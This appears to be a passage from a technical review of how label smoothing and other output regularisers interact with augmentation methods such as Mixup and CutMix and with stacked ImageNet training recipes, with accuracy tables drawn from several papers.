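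In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, smoothing made both training and test error fall faster. At some early epoch, the smoothed network may therefore have had the wider gap because it was further ahead on the training images. Any widening caused by this lead would disappear once both networks had fitted the training set.

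## Combining output regularisers with other regularisers

Using two regularisers together should raise test accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate gains if they improve the network in different ways, and by little more than one alone if they work in the same way. On ImageNet, combining output regularisers adds almost nothing over using one, but they keep most of their gain when combined with augmentation that doesn't change the labels. When the augmentation also mixes labels, the gain often shrinks or disappears, probably because mixing labels is already a form of label smoothing.

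The test is imperfect because the gains from two regularisers can also fail to add up when the network has little room left to improve, or when the two together are too strong.

### Pairs of output regularisers

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with many pairs of output methods, three runs per setting, and recorded the highest accuracy each reached on the holdout images. Plain cross-entropy scored 79.9% and label smoothing 80.4%. Adding dropout on the penultimate layer to label smoothing gave 80.3% to 80.4%, and adding a logit penalty instead gave 80.2% to 80.3%. The table compares each pair's best result with the accuracy expected if the two methods' separate gains added up.

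| Pair | Expected if gains add up (%) | Best measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing and dropout | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Label smoothing and logit penalty | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Label smoothing and logit normalisation | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy and dropout | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy and logit penalty | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy and logit normalisation | 81.1 | 80.6 |
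| Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Cosine softmax and dropout | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Cosine softmax and logit penalty | 81.2 | 80.6 |

Every pair's gain is 0.3 to 0.7 points smaller than the sum of its two regularisers' separate gains. Only two pairs beat the better of their two regularisers, each by 0.1 points, which is within what chance would produce. The highest accuracy, 80.7%, came from cosine softmax with dropout that removed only 5% of the features.

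Kornblith and colleagues varied the strength of the second method but kept the smoothing weight at 0.1, so they did not test two methods together, each at half strength. This probably matters little, because label smoothing combined with the weakest logit penalty they tried, a twelfth as strong as the strongest, still scored only 80.3%.

They conclude that these methods work through similar mechanisms. The grid doesn't show what the shared mechanism is, but it is evidence against one candidate, which is that the methods help by giving the logits a finite target. Sigmoid cross-entropy sets no such target, and adding a logit penalty supplies one. If the target explained the benefit, the penalty should have improved sigmoid cross-entropy about as much as it improved plain cross-entropy. Instead, it lowered accuracy from 80.6% to between 80.3% and 80.5%.

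Ensembles provide similar evidence. An ensemble takes the most common prediction of several networks, and it usually helps most when those networks have learned different things. Kornblith and colleagues found that ensembles of eight networks, half trained with one loss and half with another, did little better than ensembles of eight trained with a single loss.

### Output regularisers with augmentation

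Cutout blanks out a square of the image, and AutoAugment applies a learned mix of alterations. Both keep the hard label. Mixup softens the target by blending the labels along with the images. CutMix also softens it, by pasting a rectangle from one image onto another and dividing the label by area. If the rectangle has half the width and half the height of the image, the pasted image's class gets 25% of the label.

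Kornblith and colleagues combined several losses with AutoAugment and with Mixup. The table gives accuracy on the official validation images, with the improvement over plain cross-entropy in brackets.

| Loss | Standard augmentation (%) | AutoAugment (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.0 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 (+0.9) | 78.5 (+0.8) | 78.5 (+0.5) |
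| Logit penalty | 77.7 (+0.7) | 78.3 (+0.6) | 78.0 (0.0) |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 (+0.9) | 78.3 (+0.6) | 78.4 (+0.4) |

The alternative losses keep most of their advantage when training also uses AutoAugment. ResNet-50 could still improve when the second method acted on the images, so a limit in the network cannot explain why the gains from pairs of output methods did not add up.

Mixup shrinks the leads much more, and the logit penalty loses its lead. Mixup's strength probably doesn't explain this, because Kornblith and colleagues chose it separately for each loss. The table leaves out label smoothing, so it is only indirect evidence of how smoothing and Mixup interact on ImageNet.

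A slower learning rate schedule with AutoAugment raised sigmoid cross-entropy to 78.9% and cosine softmax to 78.7%. Adding Mixup brought both to 79.1%, gains of only 0.2 and 0.4 points. The benefits of the three kinds of change can therefore still add up to some extent.

### The label smoothing inside Mixup

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, show mathematically that Mixup contains a form of label smoothing. Mixup draws two training images x_i and x_j with labels y_i and y_j, and trains the network on

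x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, with target y = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The proportion λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is small, most blends are nearly all one image, and an α of 1 makes every proportion equally likely.

Since the order of the two images is arbitrary, one can always list the image with the larger share first. Call that share θ, which lies between 0.5 and 1, and its average θ̄. The second image is a random draw from the training set, so its label is on average the mean label ȳ. The average target for an image with label y_i is therefore

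θ̄ y_i + (1 − θ̄) ȳ

If every class has the same number of images, ȳ is the uniform distribution, and this is exactly the label smoothing formula with a weight of 1 − θ̄. The weight is about 0.06 for an α of 0.1, 0.10 for 0.2, 0.16 for 0.4 and 0.25 for 1. An α of 0.2, which is common on ImageNet, therefore gives about the usual amount of label smoothing.

This could partly explain the logit penalty's result. Kornblith and colleagues searched values of α from 0.1 to 0.4, so their Mixup networks already had smoothing with a weight between 0.06 and 0.16. Adding a logit penalty therefore combined two output regularisers, and the gains from such pairs are not additive. This does not explain why cosine softmax, which also limits confidence, kept a lead of 0.4 points.

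The same theorem shows that Mixup, besides smoothing labels, shrinks each image towards the average image and adds random variation to both image and target. The two variations are linked because a blend that contains more of a truck image also gives "truck" more weight in its target. In an approximation of the Mixup loss, Carratino and colleagues find a penalty on how sharply the network's output changes as the image changes. This penalty fades when the output probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They suggest that label smoothing keeps the penalty active by preventing such extreme probabilities, so that each part of Mixup makes the other more useful.

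An earlier experiment fits this account. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), who introduced *mixup*, ran an ablation study of the method on CIFAR-10, training an 18-layer ResNet with two strengths of weight decay. (They are a different group from the one that trained networks on random labels.)

| Training | Test error, weight decay 0.0001 (%) | Test error, weight decay 0.0005 (%) |
|---|---|---|
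| Plain | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Label smoothing, weight 0.1 | 5.33 | 5.17 |
| Blended images, hard label of the larger share | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Blended images, label smoothing with weight 0.2 | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Full Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |

Blending the images without softening the labels helped with weak weight decay and hurt with strong weight decay. Adding ordinary label smoothing improved both results, but full Mixup was better by a further 0.74 and 0.38 points, respectively. Mixup with an α of 1, as used here, includes smoothing with a weight of 0.25, so the amount of smoothing was similar in the last two rows. With weak weight decay, most of full Mixup's advantage over plain training therefore seems to depend on targets that match each blend, which a uniform target cannot do.

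In the same table, label smoothing lowered the error by 0.19 to 0.28 points with weak weight decay, but by only 0.01 to 0.16 points with strong weight decay, across the three smoothing weights that Zhang and colleagues tried. This matches Guo and colleagues' simplified model, in which weight decay acts like extra smoothing. However, the figures are medians over the last ten epochs, which removes the fluctuation between epochs but not between runs, and 0.2 points is only 20 test images, so it is plausible but not established that the effects of the two regularisers overlap.

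### Cutout, CutMix and ShakeDrop

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *CutMix* that label smoothing and Cutout lowered test error together but not separately. They trained PyramidNet-200, a 200-layer network with 26.8 million weights, on CIFAR-100. Test error was 16.45% with cropping and flipping alone, 16.73% with label smoothing added, 16.53% with Cutout added, and 15.61% with both added. Adding label smoothing to DropBlock, which blanks out regions of the intermediate features instead of the image, lowered test error from 15.73% to 15.16%.

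In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) extended the comparison to more combinations and to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The added methods included ShakeDrop, which adds random noise to the intermediate features during training. The table shows how adding label smoothing to each combination changed test accuracy.

| Other regulariser | CIFAR-100 without smoothing (%) | Change (points) | ImageNet without smoothing (%) | Change (points) |
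|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 83.55 | −0.28 | 76.32 | +1.37 |
| Cutout | 83.47 | +0.92 | 77.07 | +0.91 |
| Cutout and ShakeDrop | 84.09 | +2.42 | – | – |
| ShakeDrop | 84.92 | +0.03 | 77.97 | +0.11 |
| Mixup | 84.37 | −0.28 | 77.42 | +0.17 |
| Mixup and ShakeDrop | 85.09 | +0.12 | – | – |
| CutMix | 85.77 | −1.32 | 78.40 | −0.27 |
| CutMix and ShakeDrop | 86.19 | −0.02 | 78.40 | −0.30 |

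The two papers share most of their authors and report identical CIFAR-100 errors, to two decimal places, for plain training, smoothing, Cutout, and Cutout with smoothing. The second paper therefore does not independently replicate the Cutout result.

The ImageNet results fit the idea that mixed labels take the place of smoothing. Adding smoothing gained 0.9 points with Cutout, which keeps hard labels, but only 0.2 with Mixup, and it lost 0.3 with CutMix. CutMix combines labels in the same way as Mixup. When every mixing proportion is equally likely, CutMix already includes smoothing with a weight of 0.25, and adding explicit smoothing with a weight of 0.1 raises the total to about 0.33.

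ShakeDrop does not change the labels, yet it removed nearly all of the gain from label smoothing on ImageNet. The noise it adds to intermediate features may have some of the same effects as smoothing, or ShakeDrop may have left fewer mistakes for smoothing to correct.

These results differ from Kornblith and colleagues' grid partly because the grid's methods all act on the last layer or the loss, whereas Cutout acts on the images. That explains why smoothing and Cutout can both contribute, but not why they should help only together. Cutout may work better with smoothing because it removes up to a quarter of the image in these experiments, sometimes including the part that identifies the object. A hard label still pushes the network towards certainty about what remains, and smoothing weakens that push. If this is the reason, the same should happen on ImageNet, where the square also covers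 up to a quarter of the image. But there Cutout alone gained 0.75 points, smoothing alone 1.37, and the two together 1.66, which is less than the sum. The CIFAR-100 result may be specific to that network and dataset.

Chun and colleagues say smoothing gave poor results with Mixup and CutMix because smoothing labels that are already mixed makes the network's confidence too low. Their measurements of confidence support this. On CIFAR-100, adding smoothing to plain training reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 8.0 to 2.5 percentage points, but adding it to Mixup increased the mismatch from 7.9 to 15.2, and adding it to CutMix increased it from 4.9 to 7.9.

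Low confidence alone does not change which class ranks first, however, so it cannot directly explain a loss of 1.32 points in accuracy. Too much smoothing is not a convincing explanation either, because Guo and colleagues found little change in CIFAR-10 accuracy for weights up to 0.8. Some of the loss may be due to chance. Chun and colleagues give no error margins, and the two papers' figures for CutMix without smoothing differ by 0.24 points. The loss on CIFAR-100 disappeared when ShakeDrop was added.

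Another reason for caution about the CIFAR-100 errors is that Yun and colleagues report the best test error reached during training, averaged over three runs. This gives the largest advantage to methods whose accuracy peaks and then declines. Their plain network's accuracy declined after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, while the CutMix network kept improving.

### Stacked training recipes

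In practice, people usually train with a recipe that combines many regularisers, often including label smoothing. He et al. built such a recipe for ImageNet one step at a time. They began with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in sudden steps, and ended with distillation from a larger network.

| Recipe so far | ResNet-50-D (%) | Inception v3 (%) | MobileNet (%) |
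|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 77.16 | 77.50 | 71.90 |
| With cosine schedule | 77.91 | 78.19 | 72.83 |
| With label smoothing | 78.31 | 78.40 | 72.93 |
| With Mixup | 79.15 | 78.77 | 73.28 |
| With distillation | 79.29 | 78.34 | 72.51 |

Label smoothing added 0.40, 0.21 and 0.10 points, less than the cosine schedule introduced before it or Mixup introduced after it. Mixup added 0.84 points to a ResNet-50-D that already used label smoothing, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 evidence that Mixup does more than smooth the labels.

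He and colleagues measured label smoothing before they added Mixup and did not report Mixup without smoothing, so their table can't show whether smoothing still helps once Mixup is added. The full recipe combines Mixup at an α of 0.2 with an explicit smoothing weight of 0.1, for a total smoothing weight of about 0.19, and the explicit half of that total might contribute nothing.

The Mixup networks also trained for 200 epochs instead of 120, so longer training could account for some of Mixup's gain, though it seems unlikely to be the main reason. When Zhang and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its test error was 23.5% after 90 epochs and 23.6% after 200. With Mixup, the error fell from 23.3% to 22.1% between the same two points.

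Distillation helped ResNet-50-D but hurt the other two networks. Tong He and colleagues suggest that the predictions of the teacher, a larger ResNet, differed too much from those of the other two networks. The teacher had also been trained with label smoothing, which can make a network a worse teacher, as Müller and colleagues found on MNIST. But label smoothing cannot be the whole reason, because ResNet-50-D benefited from the same teacher.

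A better test is to take a strong recipe and change only the smoothing. *ResNet strikes back* (2021), which tunes modern recipes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, did this and found that label smoothing was "not effective at 300 epochs". It also found that replacing its sigmoid cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy significantly reduced accuracy. Both findings match the Mixup column of Kornblith and colleagues' table, where sigmoid cross-entropy kept its advantage and the logit penalty did not. The main ablation in *ResNet strikes back* used the same random seed for every network, so small differences in it may be due to chance.

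More recent results seem similar. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) added components individually to a basic training recipe for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing raised test accuracy from 48.53% to 49.19%, while CutMix raised it to 55.12% and AutoAugment to 55.22%. The gain from smoothing was about a tenth of the gain from either augmentation method, even though the network had much room to improve. Another study, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), reached the conclusion in its title about variants that adapt the amount of smoothing.

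In their MaxSup experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small without Mixup or CutMix to keep the training objective unchanged. This makes the comparison with label smoothing cleaner, but MaxSup's advantage of 0.4 points may not hold when training uses mixed labels.

### What happens to training accuracy

Nearly all of this evidence concerns test accuracy rather than the accuracy gap. Kornblith and colleagues report training accuracy for single losses, but not for pairs of output methods or for losses with AutoAugment or Mixup. The paper by He and colleagues gives only validation accuracy, and the comparisons by Yun and colleagues and by Chun and colleagues give only test error.

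Zhang and colleagues report training errors for one combination, Mixup with dropout inside the network's blocks, on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels replaced at random. Neither method is an output regulariser, but the result shows that test accuracy and the train-test gap do not always improve together. The training errors cover only images whose labels were left intact, and all figures come from the last epoch.

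| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.95 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| Dropout | 94.74 | 89.6 | 5.1 |
| Mixup | 97.73 | 93.6 | 4.1 |
| Mixup and dropout | 98.08 | 93.8 | 4.3 |

The combination had the highest test accuracy but a slightly wider gap than Mixup alone, because training accuracy rose by more than test accuracy. (It also used a weaker form of Mixup, with an α of 4 instead of 8, so dropout is not the only difference.)

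Zhang and colleagues found that a larger Mixup α consistently raised the training error on unmixed images and narrowed the gap. On CIFAR-10 the training error could stay very low even when every blend was half and half, but on ImageNet it rose significantly. Recipes with strong Mixup may therefore narrow the ImageNet gap by more than they improve test accuracy, because part of the narrowing comes from a poorer fit to the training images.
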